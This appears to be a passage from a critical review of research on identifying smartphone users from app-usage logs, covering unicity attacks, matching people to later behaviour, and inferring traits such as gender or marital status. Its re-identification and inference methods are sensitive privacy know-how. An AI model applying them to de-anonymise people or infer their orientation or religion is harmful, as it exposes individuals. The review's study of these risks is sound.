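The DROPOUT experiment was meant to show that the CNN still works when people use their phones less. Noor and colleagues cite the small fall in the CNN's score (3.47%, compared with 7.8% for AdaBoost) as evidence of a consistent "thread of behavior".

But the experiment removed a fifth of the images, and each day had 15, so on average 12 versions of every day remained. The chance of losing all 15 versions of a given day was 0.2¹⁵, so the chance of losing even one of the 4,451 days completely was about 1 in 7 million. The experiment therefore tested how the network performs with somewhat fewer copies of the same days. Each test image still had about nine other versions of its day in the other folds.

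Some of the reported fall in the DROPOUT scores may have nothing to do with missing data. Noor and colleagues compared each DROPOUT score with the best score for that type of image, which may have come from an experiment with only light or only heavy blur. DROPOUT used all the blur sizes, so the fair comparison was with the experiment that used all the images.

A real period of inactivity would leave a gap in a day image, or a missing day. Researchers could imitate this by deleting several hours of events from the test days before drawing the images.

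### Fifteen students and no strangers

An average over 15 people can hide large differences between them. An error rate of 3.2% could mean that the network made a few mistakes with everyone, or that it got about half of one student's images wrong and everyone else's right. Noor and colleagues do not give separate scores for each student, but they call their work a small case study and say it needs comparisons with more classifiers.

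An app-based lock or a police search would also have to handle strangers, who were not part of this closed-set test, and perhaps people who imitate the owner. Neal's project page, *Mobile Biometrics*, describes simulated attackers who obtained a person's usage data and replayed it with some changes. The software wrongly accepted up to 30 to 50% of these attempts. Tests with ordinary users sometimes gave much lower error rates, which the page describes as misleading.

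In a larger test cited by Noor and colleagues, software ranked the right person among the first ten of 111 people in 88.4% of cases, far better than the 9% expected by chance. But putting the right person in the top ten is much easier than ranking them first.

The group does not seem to have published a stricter test of the same logs. Neal's project page lists ten papers up to 2019, none of which is the CNN study or a follow-up to it. The closest later work is *Mood Versus Identity* (Neal and Canavan, 2020), which identified 27 people from daily summaries of their phone use. The summaries covered calls, texts, photos and movement as well as apps, with an average of 35.5 days per person. Neal and Canavan combined three standard classifiers, left out one day at a time for testing, and reached an average F-score of 83%.

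That result makes it more likely that the CNN also picked up some real differences between people. The study used only one summary per day, so no blurred copies could leak between the training and test data, and random guessing among 27 people would score under 4%. Individual scores ranged from 52% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's score. But the training data again included days before and after each test day, all within about six weeks, so the study provides little evidence about whether habits last.

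### A test that would avoid these faults

Researchers could check the most serious fault by changing only one step. They would divide the days into folds before making the blurred copies, so that all versions of a day stay in the same fold. The difference between the old and new scores would show how much the leak between training and test data had contributed. Georgiev and colleagues take a similar precaution with touch data by never splitting a recording session between training and testing.

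Testing persistence requires a gap in time between the training and test data. All 15 logs cover early May to 1 November 2012, so researchers could train the network on May to July, skip August, and test it on September and October. Using the same dates for everyone would prevent the network from ruling students out by an image's date. The test would be demanding because it would run from the end of one academic year into the next, when students' routines are likely to change. Schmitt and colleagues also split their logs chronologically.

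Researchers would also need to be able to draw each image without knowing whose log it shows. PERDAY images already meet this condition. For GLOBAL images, they would calculate each app's share from the training days only. They would leave out LOCAL images and test only on unblurred images, since a real log would not come in 15 versions.

Researchers could include strangers by training the network on ten students and adding days from the other five to the test. The network would have to identify each of the ten correctly and return no name for the five. Researchers would choose the threshold for returning no name on separate validation days, then repeat the test with different groups of five. Results for each student would show whether the method works for most people or only for those with unusual phones.

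The hardest part is telling whether the network recognises the person or the phone. Removing background services and manufacturers' software from the logs would help, but the remaining apps might still reflect the model of phone or an old choice about what to install. A better dataset would record only apps that people open themselves, on identical phones. The most informative cases would be people who switch to a different model during the study. If software trained on logs from the old phone still recognised them on the new one, it would have learned something about the person.

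## How few apps are enough to single a person out

Fifteen students are too few to show how distinctive app use is in a large population. Researchers with data from thousands or millions of phones have studied a simpler problem that needs no neural network. They assume an attacker knows a few of the apps a person uses, and count how often only one record in the dataset contains all of those apps. The share of people singled out this way is called the dataset's unicity for that number of apps.

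### Unicity in a table of five people

This invented table shows which of six apps five people used.

| | WhatsApp | Maps | Spotify | Bus timetable | Chess | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | | yes | | |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Carla | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| David | yes | | yes | | yes | |
| Emma | yes | | | yes | | yes |
| Number of users | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

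Suppose the attacker knows two of Anna's three apps. Anna, Ben and Carla all have WhatsApp and Maps, and Anna and Emma both have WhatsApp and the bus timetable. Only Anna has both Maps and the bus timetable, so two of her apps picked at random single her out one time in three.

| | Pairs that fit only this person | Do the two rarest apps fit only this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 of 3 | Yes |
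| Ben | 0 of 3 | No |
| Carla | 0 of 3 | No |
| David | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Emma | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Unicity | 33% | 60% |

No attack on this table can do better than 60%, because Ben and Carla have the same fingerprint. An attacker who knows that Ben uses Maps and Spotify can't tell which of the two records is his, but can still learn that he uses WhatsApp, because both records contain it. Achara and colleagues warn of this "homogeneity attack", which unicity does not measure.

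### Two attacks on 3.5 million fingerprints

Sekara and colleagues made the same kind of count for 3,556,083 Sony phone users in 33 countries, using data from February 2016 to January 2017. The data covered 1.1 million apps from Google Play and excluded preinstalled apps, such as the alarm clock. For their main result, the researchers merged each person's 12 monthly fingerprints into a yearly one containing every app the person used. A yearly fingerprint had 76 apps on average, and 99.7% of the yearly fingerprints were unique.

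The random attack, in which the attacker knows four apps drawn at random from a person's fingerprint, singled out 21.8% of people. The popularity attack, in which the attacker knows the person's four least popular apps, singled out 91.2%.

The gap arises because a few apps had millions of users, while the overwhelming majority had only a couple. Suppose one of Anna's 76 apps has no other user in the dataset. Four of her apps picked at random would include it only about 5% of the time (4 out of 76), but her four rarest apps always would.

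Apps don't need to be very rare to identify someone. If two unrelated apps each have 300 users among 3.5 million people, the expected number of people who use both by chance is about 0.03. Anyone who uses both is therefore likely to be the only one. Related apps, such as two from the same airline, would share many more users.

### What the attacker would have to know

Sekara and colleagues call both attacks unrealistic. They treat the random attack as a baseline, because people usually reveal more than a few random apps. They call the popularity attack an upper bound, because the attacker would have to know exactly which of a person's apps have the fewest users.

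Their abstract misleadingly describes the popularity attack as "a simple strategy based on public information". Google Play's download numbers are public, but they show only that an app is rare, and an attacker would still have to find out that Anna uses it. The attack also didn't use those numbers. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018), an earlier version of the study, explains that the attack used popularity within the dataset, and suggests that a real attacker could use the download numbers instead.

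The upper bound applies only to attackers who know four apps and nothing else. Sekara and colleagues note that knowing when or for how long someone used an app would make fingerprints more distinctive. Even for four apps, the bound is approximate. If Anna's two rarest apps control the same brand of hearing aid, they may have the same users, so replacing one of them with a slightly more popular app could narrow the search further.

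An attacker could also do worse than the random attack. Someone who glances at Anna's phone on a train will probably see a popular app, which narrows down who she is less than a random app from her list would. Tu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Your Apps Give You Away*, found this difference in a week of network traffic from 1.37 million people in Shanghai. Among people with more than ten apps, four random apps were enough to single out 88%, while the four apps they used most singled out 76%. Both rates are far above 21.8%, but Tu and colleagues also ranked the known apps by how often the person used them, which gives the attacker extra information.

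They also tested knowledge of individual moments of use, which is closer to what a bystander might have. Three random moments singled out 82% of people when the attacker knew the app and the time to within five minutes, but only about 35% when the time was accurate to within an hour. When it was accurate only to within a day, even five moments singled out 13%. This rate is probably so low partly because a random moment usually involves an app the person uses often.

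### The size of the crowd

Sekara and colleagues calculated their rates from 20 random samples of 10,000 people. They probably compared each sampled person with all 3.5 million fingerprints, because their definition requires a person to be the only match "in the dataset". Results from the 2018 version support this reading. If they had compared each person only with the other 9,999 in the sample, their rates would be weak evidence of how many people are unique among millions.

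| People in the dataset | Singled out by five random apps | Singled out by five rarest apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45.9% | 96.6% |
| 2 million | 37.3% | 94.2% |
| 3.5 million | 32.1% | 92.7% |

If the crowd had always been 10,000 people, the size of the dataset would have made no difference. The samples therefore affect only the precision of the rates. In one sample of 10,000, chance would typically move a rate of 21.8% by about 0.4 percentage points. It would move an average of 20 samples by less.

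The table also shows that a larger crowd protects people much better against the random attack than against the popularity attack. In the 2018 version, Sekara and colleagues extended the curve for the five rarest apps to 35 million people and estimated that 75% to 80% of them would still be singled out. They describe this estimate as highly uncertain.

Achara and colleagues had tested such estimates by fitting a curve to part of a dataset of phone locations and using it to predict unicity among a million people. When they fitted the curve to 50,000 people or fewer, the prediction was off by as much as 60 percentage points. With 100,000 people, the average error was 5 points. They concluded that their own app dataset, with about 55,000 people, was probably too small to predict unicity among all Android users.

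Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a better way to make these predictions. In tests on lists of apps, purchases and phone calls, their model had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points when predicting results for a population ten times larger. However, the app lists came from only 31,100 people, and Rocher and colleagues include app use among the techniques that researchers have not shown to work on large populations.

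### Summer and winter, Finland and the United States

People's monthly app fingerprints were more distinctive from June to August. The share of people singled out was 4.1 percentage points higher with five random apps, which Sekara and colleagues translate into about 145,000 more people, and 5.4 points higher with the five rarest apps. Travel, weather, sport and fitness apps became more popular in summer, while education and business apps became less popular. The researchers suggest that people change their apps when they change their routines. However, the data cover only one summer, which included the European football championship, so it's unclear whether the same thing happens every year.

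Tu and colleagues report that people's apps differed more on weekdays than at weekends. They suggest that people use apps related to their jobs on weekdays and spend weekends on more similar activities, such as music and shopping. But they compared five weekdays with two weekend days, and the difference could arise because people have time to use more apps in five days.

Differences between countries were much larger. Five random apps from a monthly fingerprint singled out between 41.2% of people (in Finland) and 66.5% (in the United States). Sekara and colleagues calculated these rates using samples of 20,000 people from one country at a time, so they are not comparable with the 32.1% for the whole dataset, where each person had to stand out among 3.5 million others.

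To explain the differences, the researchers built a statistical model with five characteristics of each country, which accounted for 78% of the variation under the random attack. The most informative was how unevenly users were spread across apps. They describe this with a power law:

P(p) ∝ p^(−β)

Here P(p) is the relative frequency of apps that reach a share *p* of users. A higher β means that rare apps make up a larger proportion of all apps. β was 1.74 in Finland and 1.84 in the United States, so apps with a given share of users outnumber apps with ten times that share by about 55 to 1 in Finland and 69 to 1 in the United States.

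Under the popularity attack, only the median number of apps per person helped explain the differences. This makes sense because a longer list is more likely to contain a few very rare apps.

These explanations are plausible, but a correlation across 33 countries can't establish a cause. Everyone sampled was also a Sony customer, and the kind of person who buys a Sony phone may differ between Finland and the United States. Sekara and colleagues expect their results to apply to all Android phones because they left out Sony's own apps, but this only removes a bias in the apps and doesn't correct for who bought the phones.

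### Two earlier studies

In a 2015 study, Achara and colleagues found that two apps were enough to single out a person 75% of the time, and four apps about 95% of the time. They used data from Carat, a University of Helsinki research project whose app recorded which apps were running whenever the battery level changed. The researchers treated all the apps recorded for a person between March and October 2013 as that person's list of installed apps, although an app that never ran would be missing. The lists had 42 apps on average, and 98.9% of the lists were unique.

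These rates are much higher than the 21.8% for the random attack, partly because the crowd was smaller and partly because Achara and colleagues counted differently. They defined unicity as

unicity = (sets of K apps found in exactly one record) / (sets of K apps found in at least one record)

This definition counts each set of apps once, however many people have it. The invented table contains nine different pairs, and five of them fit only one person, so its unicity is 56% instead of 33%. WhatsApp and Maps is one of the other four pairs and counts only once, although three people have it. Achara and colleagues also tried picking a person first and then some of that person's apps, as Sekara and colleagues later did. This gave a unicity up to 50 percentage points lower for small numbers of apps.

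They consider their definition more general because it assumes that an attacker is equally likely to know any set of apps. But this definition gives far more weight to people with long lists of apps. Someone with 42 apps has about 112,000 possible sets of four, while the person with the longest list in the data, 541 apps, has about 3.5 billion. Picking a person first, and then a set of their apps, is a better way to measure the risk to a typical person.

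Sekara and colleagues say their 91.2% confirms this earlier work. The two figures are close, but theirs is based on each person's four rarest apps, while the earlier one is based on all sets of four apps in a much smaller group of people.

An attacker who knows enough about a person's common apps does not need the rare ones. *Differentiating Smartphone Users by App Usage* (Welke, Andone and colleagues, 2016) studied 46,726 participants in the Menthal project, 46% of them under 21. Based on only the 500 most popular apps, 99.67% of participants (all but 153) had a unique fingerprint. With only the 60 most popular apps, 99.4% still did. (Sekara and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 99.4% figure to Achara and colleagues.) Removing rare apps from a dataset may therefore not be enough to protect people.

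However, this test gives the attacker far more information than four apps would, because the attacker knows whether or not the person used each of the 60 apps. Sixty yes-or-no answers allow about a billion billion combinations.

Welke and colleagues also counted how many apps a person would have to start or stop using to match the most similar other person. The average was 26 among the top 500 apps and 4.9 among the top 60. They conclude that it is almost impossible to hide in the crowd. But they observed some people for one day and others for up to 216 days, and people tend to use more apps over a longer period. Some of the differences between fingerprints may therefore reflect how long they observed each person.

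### What a unique match leaves open

A unique match can be the wrong person if the right one is not in the dataset. For example, an app with only one user among 3.5 million Sony customers could have thousands of users with other phones.

Unicity also does not account for how an attacker would learn which apps someone uses. Achara and colleagues describe one possibility. An advertising company whose code is built into several of Anna's apps can know that she has them. If another company gave it a pseudonymised dataset of complete app lists, it could use those apps to find her record and learn about all her others. The apps containing its code may be neither random nor especially rare, so neither 21.8% nor 91.2% is a good estimate of its chances of finding her record.

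The most important limitation is that the researchers took the known apps from the same record they then searched for, so the right record always matched and they only had to check whether any others did. A real attacker might know Anna's apps from July and have a dataset from October. People in the study by Sekara and colleagues used 23 apps in an average month but 76 over the year, so most of a person's yearly apps were missing from a typical month. Welke and colleagues left the question "Can we identify users when we see them again?" for future work.

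## Whether people can be matched to their own later behaviour

An app-usage pattern that identifies someone in July helps identify them in October only if their habits have changed little. To test this, researchers train software on logs from one period and have it identify the same people in logs from a later one. Among several hundred people, the software picks the right person far more often than chance would, but less than half the time.

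### Early tests with few apps or few people

Do and Gatica-Perez (2010), in *By their apps you shall understand them*, recorded how 111 people in Europe used Nokia smartphones over one to eight months. They kept only the five most used functions: calls, text messages, internet, camera and photo gallery. For each quarter of the day, they noted whether each person had used each function zero, one or two, three or four, or more times.

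Of the two methods compared, the simpler one counts how often each level of use occurred for each person. The other, a topic model, treats every day as a mix of a few patterns that many people share, such as texting all day, and estimates how much each person follows each pattern. To identify someone from several days of data, both methods multiply the probabilities for each day, so each extra day adds evidence.

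| Days of use to identify | Right person first, simple counts | Right person first, topic model | Right person in first ten, topic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 11.7% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 31.0% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 47.7% | 49.3% | 88.4% |

About four times as many people could be identified from eight days of data as from one. But Do and Gatica-Perez picked the test days at random from each person's record, so most test days had training days both before and after them. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether habits last.

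Tu and colleagues had far more people but only a week of data, and they did not try to match anyone to later behaviour.

Mahbub and colleagues kept the training and test periods apart by sorting each record by time, training on the earliest 70% and testing on the rest. Their best method for authentication was a hidden Markov model. In such a model, the owner moves between unobserved states, which might correspond to commuting or relaxing at home, and each state makes some apps more likely than others.

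New apps are a problem for this method because a plain model gives any app missing from the training data a probability of zero, so one new game would make the owner look like an intruder. Mahbub and colleagues gave new apps a small probability instead. New apps also help distinguish a stranger from the owner, because a stranger uses more apps that aren't in the owner's history. When Mahbub and colleagues deleted new apps from the test data in a simpler matching method, the equal error rate rose from 34.3% to 42.5%.

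The hidden Markov model's equal error rate was 16.2% on a dataset of 99 people and between 30% and 37%, depending on the settings, on another of 26 people. The 26 people all had the same model of phone and belonged to the same institution. The 99 people had installed a logging app from Google Play, and their phones were set to different languages, so the logs list Android's system software under Spanish, English and Finnish names. Mahbub and colleagues deliberately kept these names and treated the language as part of the biometric. The language differences may have contributed to the lower error rate, but they would not help detect a thief, because activity on a stolen phone would still be logged in the owner's language.

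The method detects intruders quickly, but the figure of two and a half minutes comes from the average score of the 26 people, and with the same amount of past use the equal error rate was about 32%. Even 16% would be far too high for picking someone from a long list, because about 125 of 779 strangers would pass as the owner.

### A week of app use, tested on the next day

Heather Shaw and colleagues, in *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*, tried to pick one person out of 780. They combined five existing datasets and kept 21 apps that more than a quarter of the people used. For each app and each day, they calculated how many standard deviations a person's use was above or below the average. They did this separately for pickups (the number of times a person opened the app) and for the time spent on it.

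They then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. They trained each of the 3,120 trees on a different random sample of the training days, with only four randomly chosen apps as candidates at each branch. The trees therefore make different errors, many of which cancel out in the vote.

| | Pickups | Time spent | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person first | 35.8% | 38.5% | 0.13% |
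| Right person in first ten | 73.5% | 75.3% | 1.3% |

The forest ranked the right person first for 279 of the 780 people when it used pickups and for 300 when it used time spent. The difference of 21 people is small enough to be due to chance.

Shaw and colleagues trained the forest on each person's first six days and tested it on the seventh, so the gap between training and testing is about as short as it could be. If someone was on holiday or had just discovered a new app, this would probably affect both the training days and the test day. The test is slightly harder for people with seven consecutive days of data, because their training data don't include the day of the week used for the test.

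Lancaster University's press release, *How picking up your smartphone could reveal your identity*, describes the test as using a single day of anonymous activity but does not mention that this was usually the day after training ended.

The researchers had enough data for a harder test. People had an average of 37 days of data, and some had as many as 377, but the forests used only 5,460 of the 28,692 days. Testing the same forests on the fourteenth or thirtieth day of every long enough record would have shown how quickly accuracy falls.

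Shaw and colleagues also compared longer periods, though they did not try to identify anyone from this comparison. They averaged each person's profile separately over the first and second halves of the record. For pickups, the average correlation between the two halves was 0.89 for the same person and 0.23 for two different people. For single days, the averages were 0.73 and 0.30. Averaging over many days therefore makes people easier to tell apart, as it did in the Nokia data.

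It is unclear how much of this consistency comes from the person rather than the phone. The 21 apps include Gallery, Photos, Internet and Messaging, and which of these someone uses may depend on what the manufacturer installed. The paper suggests that investigators could find a suspect's new phone this way, but the test did not involve a change of phone.

### Matching the first half of a log to the second

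In a stricter test in 2026, Schmitt and colleagues sorted each person's log by time and cut it in half. For each earlier half, they searched all the later halves for the one from the same person. They did this in three cohorts: 243 Danish teenagers, 262 young people in Germany aged 14 to 25, and 1,467 users of the *one sec* app from around the world.

Their method involves no training in the usual sense. It turns each half into a list of numbers, subtracts the average person's list and compares the results using cosine similarity:

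similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the *i*-th numbers in the two lists after the subtraction. The result is 1 if two people deviate from the average in the same proportions, and −1 if they deviate in exactly opposite ways. This invented example uses the shares of three apps.

| | Snapchat | TikTok | Instagram | Similarity to Anna's first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
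| Anna, first half | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Anna, second half | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Carla, second half | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Ben, second half | 40% | 30% | 30% | −0.87 |

Anna's habits have changed, but the second half of her own data is still the closest match to the first. If the average were not subtracted, all three similarities would be above 0.86, because everyone uses Snapchat most.

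The real lists were longer. The best combination joined the share of each app, the transition table and the weekly heatmap of 224 bins. The heatmap worked best with the probability that the person was active in each 45-minute bin. Using each bin's share of the week's openings worked less well, perhaps because a single evening of constant checking can distort the shares.

| | Denmark | Germany | Worldwide |
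|---|---|---|---|
| People | 243 | 262 | 1,467 |
| Right person first, best combination | 22.2% | 21.8% | 15.3% |
| Right person in first five, best combination | 39.5% | 42.0% | 29.9% |
| Median rank, best combination | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Right person first, timing alone | 18.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Median rank, timing alone | 14 | 16.5 | 68 |
| Times better than chance, best combination | 54 | 57 | 224 |
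| Times better than chance, timing alone | 45 | 36 | 122 |

Guessing would match one person correctly on average, however large the cohort. The multiples of chance are therefore also the numbers of people whom the software matched correctly: 54 of the 243 Danish teenagers, for example. (The paper's text gives slightly different multiples of 51, 57 and 218. The 218 comes from dividing by a rounded chance level, and the 51 seems to belong to a combination of features that did slightly worse.)

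The software matched 45 of the Danish teenagers using only the times when they opened any of the monitored apps, without any record of which app it was. Many of the teenagers follow similar school timetables, which should make them harder to tell apart. Some of this success may come from how much people use their phones rather than when. Subtracting the average leaves a heavy user with mostly positive numbers and a light user with mostly negative ones, whatever their daily rhythm.

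### What lowers and what raises these scores

The logs contained very few apps per person. People had an average of 3.65 monitored apps in the Danish cohort, 3.52 in the worldwide one and apparently 1.79 in the German one, compared with the 23 apps per month that Sekara and colleagues recorded. A complete log would probably make people much easier to match.

The Danish test was probably also made harder by a change in the teenagers' behaviour. After two weeks, *one sec* began to interrupt them when they opened a monitored app, and their average number of openings fell from 44 to 29 a day. If the test used all six weeks of data, as seems likely, the software had to match mostly undisturbed behaviour with behaviour during the intervention.

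Other features of the study probably raised the scores. In the German and worldwide cohorts, users chose which apps *one sec* should monitor. This setting would usually stay the same in both halves even if the person's behaviour changed. In the Danish cohort, everyone had the same list of ten apps. Adding app information to the timing data raised top-1 accuracy by 3.7 percentage points in Denmark, compared with 8.0 in Germany and 7.0 worldwide. The software may therefore have recognised some people by their settings.

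Time zones may also have helped in the worldwide cohort. In universal time, someone in California looks very different from someone in Berlin, even if both check their phones at breakfast. As a rough estimate, software that sorted everyone perfectly into five time zones and then guessed within each zone would match five people on average, compared with one by pure guessing. Timing alone did 122 times better than chance, so time zones can explain only part of the result. They can't explain the Danish and German results, because each of those cohorts comes from a single time zone.

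Schmitt and colleagues also chose the 45-minute bins by trying sizes from 5 to 60 minutes, but they do not say which data they used to compare them. If they picked the size that matched the most people in the test, the scores are slightly too high. Picking the best combination of features after seeing the results would inflate the scores in the same way. With 243 people, five lucky matches add about two percentage points. Choosing the settings on one cohort and testing them on another would remove this doubt.

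Finally, the second half begins as soon as the first ends, so in the Danish and German cohorts, which have six weeks of data, the midpoints of the halves are only about three weeks apart. The results show that many people remain recognisable over several weeks, but not how recognisable they would be after a year.

### Lasting routines and changing apps

Studies of daily routines provide evidence over longer periods. In *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines*, Luong and Aledavood (2026) analysed data from 1,086 people in three groups: US office workers, US students, and people in Finland with and without depression. They sorted days into eight types by sleep, movement and screen time, without information about apps. On average, each person's two most common types accounted for 58% of their days.

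The researchers compared the shares of the eight types in the first and second halves of each person's record. For the office workers and the Finnish group, each half covered 135 days, so the comparison spans about nine months. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. Among the office workers, the average difference was 0.116 between the two halves of a person's record and 0.148 between that person and others. The other two groups showed the same pattern.

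This is good evidence that routines persist, but it does not measure how often software could identify someone. The distances vary a lot from person to person, with standard deviations of 0.047 and 0.023. If both distances follow a bell curve and are independent, about 27% of the office workers would differ more from their own past than from the average other person. Identification is harder still, because a person's own past has to be a closer match than every other person on the list.

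Luong and Aledavood also designed their measure to study routines, which makes it a weak identifier. They sorted each person's shares from largest to smallest, which discarded the type of day each share belonged to. Someone who spends 40% of days in the office and 20% at home has the same two largest shares as someone who spends 40% of nights out and 20% of days asleep. A second measure keeps the types and records how often one follows another. The same calculation on that measure suggests that only about 11% of the office workers would differ more from their own past than from the average other person.

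The apps people use change faster than these results might suggest. Sekara and colleagues found that app fingerprints drift at a roughly constant average rate from month to month, and the earlier version of their study also found drift when comparing February's fingerprint with those of later months. Neither version gives the rate in the text, but it can be roughly estimated from the average number of apps in a fingerprint, which was 23 for a month and 76 for a year. About 53 of the year's apps first appeared after the first month, or nearly five a month. At least a fifth of the apps used in a typical month had therefore not been used the month before, and the true share is higher because people also return to apps they had stopped using.

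Both findings can be true. Someone can check their phone at the same times every day and keep using WhatsApp and YouTube while trying and dropping several other apps each month. The tests by Shaw and colleagues and by Schmitt and colleagues relied on the stable part of this behaviour, because they used common apps or ones the owner had chosen to monitor.

This matters for the attack with the four rarest apps, which singled out 91.2% of people within the same year's data. If people mostly install rare apps for a single trip or event, those apps would no longer identify them a few months later. If the rare apps serve a lasting need, such as controlling a hearing aid, they would keep identifying the same people for years. Sekara and colleagues report the drift only for whole fingerprints, so their results do not show which kind of rare app is more common.

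### From hundreds of people to a million

The top ten of 780 people is the top 1.3% of the list. If the same share of strangers fits better when the list grows, the shortlist has to grow in proportion:

10 × 1,000,000 / 780 ≈ 12,800

A search among a million people would therefore need a shortlist of about 12,800 to keep the same 75% chance of including the right person. Someone picked at random from that list would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being the right person.

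Ranking first on the smaller list doesn't guarantee ranking first on the larger one either. If one stranger in a thousand fits Anna's record better than she does, she could still rank first among 780 people but would rank about 1,000th among a million.

Schmitt and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the assumption that the median rank grows in proportion to the length of the list. With timing alone, the median rank was 14 of 243 in Denmark, 16.5 of 262 in Germany and 68 of 1,467 worldwide, which is 5.8%, 6.3% and 4.6% of the list. The relative position is similar even though the worldwide list is about six times as long. However, the worldwide cohort had longer records and differences in time zone that helped with matching, and no cohort is close to a million people.

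More data would shorten the list. In the Nokia study, using eight days of data instead of one improved the average rank of the right person from 21.3 to 4.5. The same proportional improvement would reduce the shortlist from 12,800 people to about 2,700, which is still far too many to identify one person.

App use alone is unlikely to identify a stranger among millions, but it becomes much more useful when other information has narrowed the search. Suppose a company knows the city and phone model behind an unnamed record, and only 1,000 people in its database fit. The top 1.3% is then 13 people, and one more fact, such as an approximate age, might leave only one.

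### What deep learning adds

None of the chronological tests described here used a neural network. Mahbub and colleagues considered recurrent networks but judged their two datasets too small to train them. Shaw and colleagues say that they could not train neural networks on their computing cluster because there were too many people to tell apart. Six days of 21 numbers per person is also very little for a network to learn from. Schmitt and colleagues used only cosine similarity.

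Even setting aside the suspected leak between its training and test data, the CNN that scored 96.8% had an easier task because it chose among only 15 people. We can use the results of Shaw and colleagues to estimate how their random forest would do on such a short list, by drawing 14 strangers at random from their 779 and keeping the forest's ranking.

| Rank among 780 people, using time spent | Share of people | Chance of ranking first among 15 |
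|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 100% |
| 2 to 10 | 36.8% | 85% to 98% |
| 11 or lower | 24.7% | 0% to 83% |

Someone who ranks above all 779 strangers also ranks above any 14 of them. Adding up the rows gives an overall accuracy of 70% to 95%. A simple method using one day's totals for 21 common apps might therefore come close to the CNN's score on a list of the same length. The data differ too much for an exact comparison, but the CNN's high score is not evidence that the task needs deep learning.

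More complex methods brought modest gains over simpler ones when researchers compared them on the same data. The topic model of Do and Gatica-Perez was about as good as simple counts at ranking the right person first, but better at placing that person in the top ten when it was given four or eight days of data. In the larger dataset of Mahbub and colleagues, the hidden Markov model had an equal error rate of 16.2%, compared with 17.6% for an ordinary Markov chain, which only considers how often one observation follows another. A cruder method that compared sequences item by item had a much higher rate of 30.6%.

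Deep learning could still help because cosine similarity does not learn which differences between people last, so a passing enthusiasm for a game can count as much as a habit of many years. A neural network could learn to distinguish lasting differences from passing ones using pairs of earlier and later logs. During training, it would turn each log into a short list of numbers and adjust its weights so that the lists are close together for logs from the same person and far apart for logs from different people.

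Such a network would not need an output for each person, so researchers could test it on people outside its training data. They could train it on pairs from the worldwide cohort of Schmitt and colleagues and test it on the Danish and German cohorts. Cosine similarity matched 54 people in the Danish cohort and 57 in the German one, and the number of additional people the network matched would directly measure what deep learning adds.

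## Inferring personal traits and circumstances from app use

Attribute inference from an app-usage log means guessing traits such as whether Anna is married, owns a car or has depression. Sometimes a single app reveals the trait, but more often a model has to estimate it from all her apps together.

### Apps that give a trait away

*You Are What Apps You Use* (Malmi and Weber, 2016) studied 3,760 Android users in the United States who were paid to let a market research company track their phones. The data listed the apps each person used at least once in a month in 2015, and details such as gender and marital status. The study compared equal numbers of men and women, and of married and single people, so each group would make up about 50% of the users of an app unrelated to the trait.

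| App | Users | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Period Tracker | 79 | 97% women |
| Grindr | 41 | 97% men |
| OkCupid | 69 | 98% single |
| Tinder | 219 | 85% single |
| Gospel Library | 39 | 74% married |

Some of these apps suggest traits other than the one listed in the table. Using Grindr, a gay dating app, may indicate sexual orientation, and using Gospel Library, a Latter-day Saints app, may indicate religion. Malmi and Weber did not test either inference.

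Even an app that strongly predicts a trait can lead to wrong conclusions about some of its users. About one in seven Tinder users in the sample was married, and about two users of Period Tracker were men, who may have shared a phone or followed a partner's cycle. The absence of an app is much weaker evidence than its presence. About 560 women in the sample used Pinterest, but at most 133 used either of the two period trackers that best predicted gender, so most women used neither.

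Seneviratne, Seneviratne and colleagues had earlier used individual apps to infer which languages people speak and whether they are in a relationship. They could not tie gender directly to the presence of particular apps, so in *Your Installed Apps Reveal Your Gender and More!* (2015) they trained a model on features of the whole list of installed apps.

### Combining many weak clues

To build such a model, researchers start with people whose traits they know, for example from a questionnaire. They turn each person's app use into numbers, and a classifier learns how strongly each number is associated with the trait. The classifier can then estimate the probability that someone else has the trait.

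Malmi and Weber gave each person 8,840 yes-or-no entries, one for every app with at least ten users. Their classifier was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each app the person uses and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the person used app *i* and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that app, and b is a constant. In the model for gender, positive weights raise the probability that the person is a man. ESPN has a weight of 0.81, Tinder 0.63 and Pinterest −1.03. If Ben uses all three, his total is 0.41, ignoring b and his other apps, which gives a 60% probability that he is a man. Without Pinterest, the total would be 1.44 and the probability 81%. People in the study used 83 apps on average, so many small weights can add up to a confident prediction.

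| Trait | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 82.3% | 0.90 |
| Aged 18 to 32, or older | 77.1% | 0.85 |
| White or non-white | 72.7% | 0.80 |
| Married or single | 72.5% | 0.79 |
| Children or no children | 63.5% | 0.69 |
| Household income up to $40,000, or higher | 60.3% | 0.65 |

Guessing would be 50% accurate for every trait because the groups were equal in size. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person from one group than to a random person from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The model's predictions had much higher confidence for some people than for others, and for half of the people it could predict gender with 97% accuracy.

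Rare apps helped considerably in predicting gender. When Malmi and Weber kept only the 125 apps that at least 10% of people used, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.6%. Counting the apps in each of 48 categories gave 74.6%.

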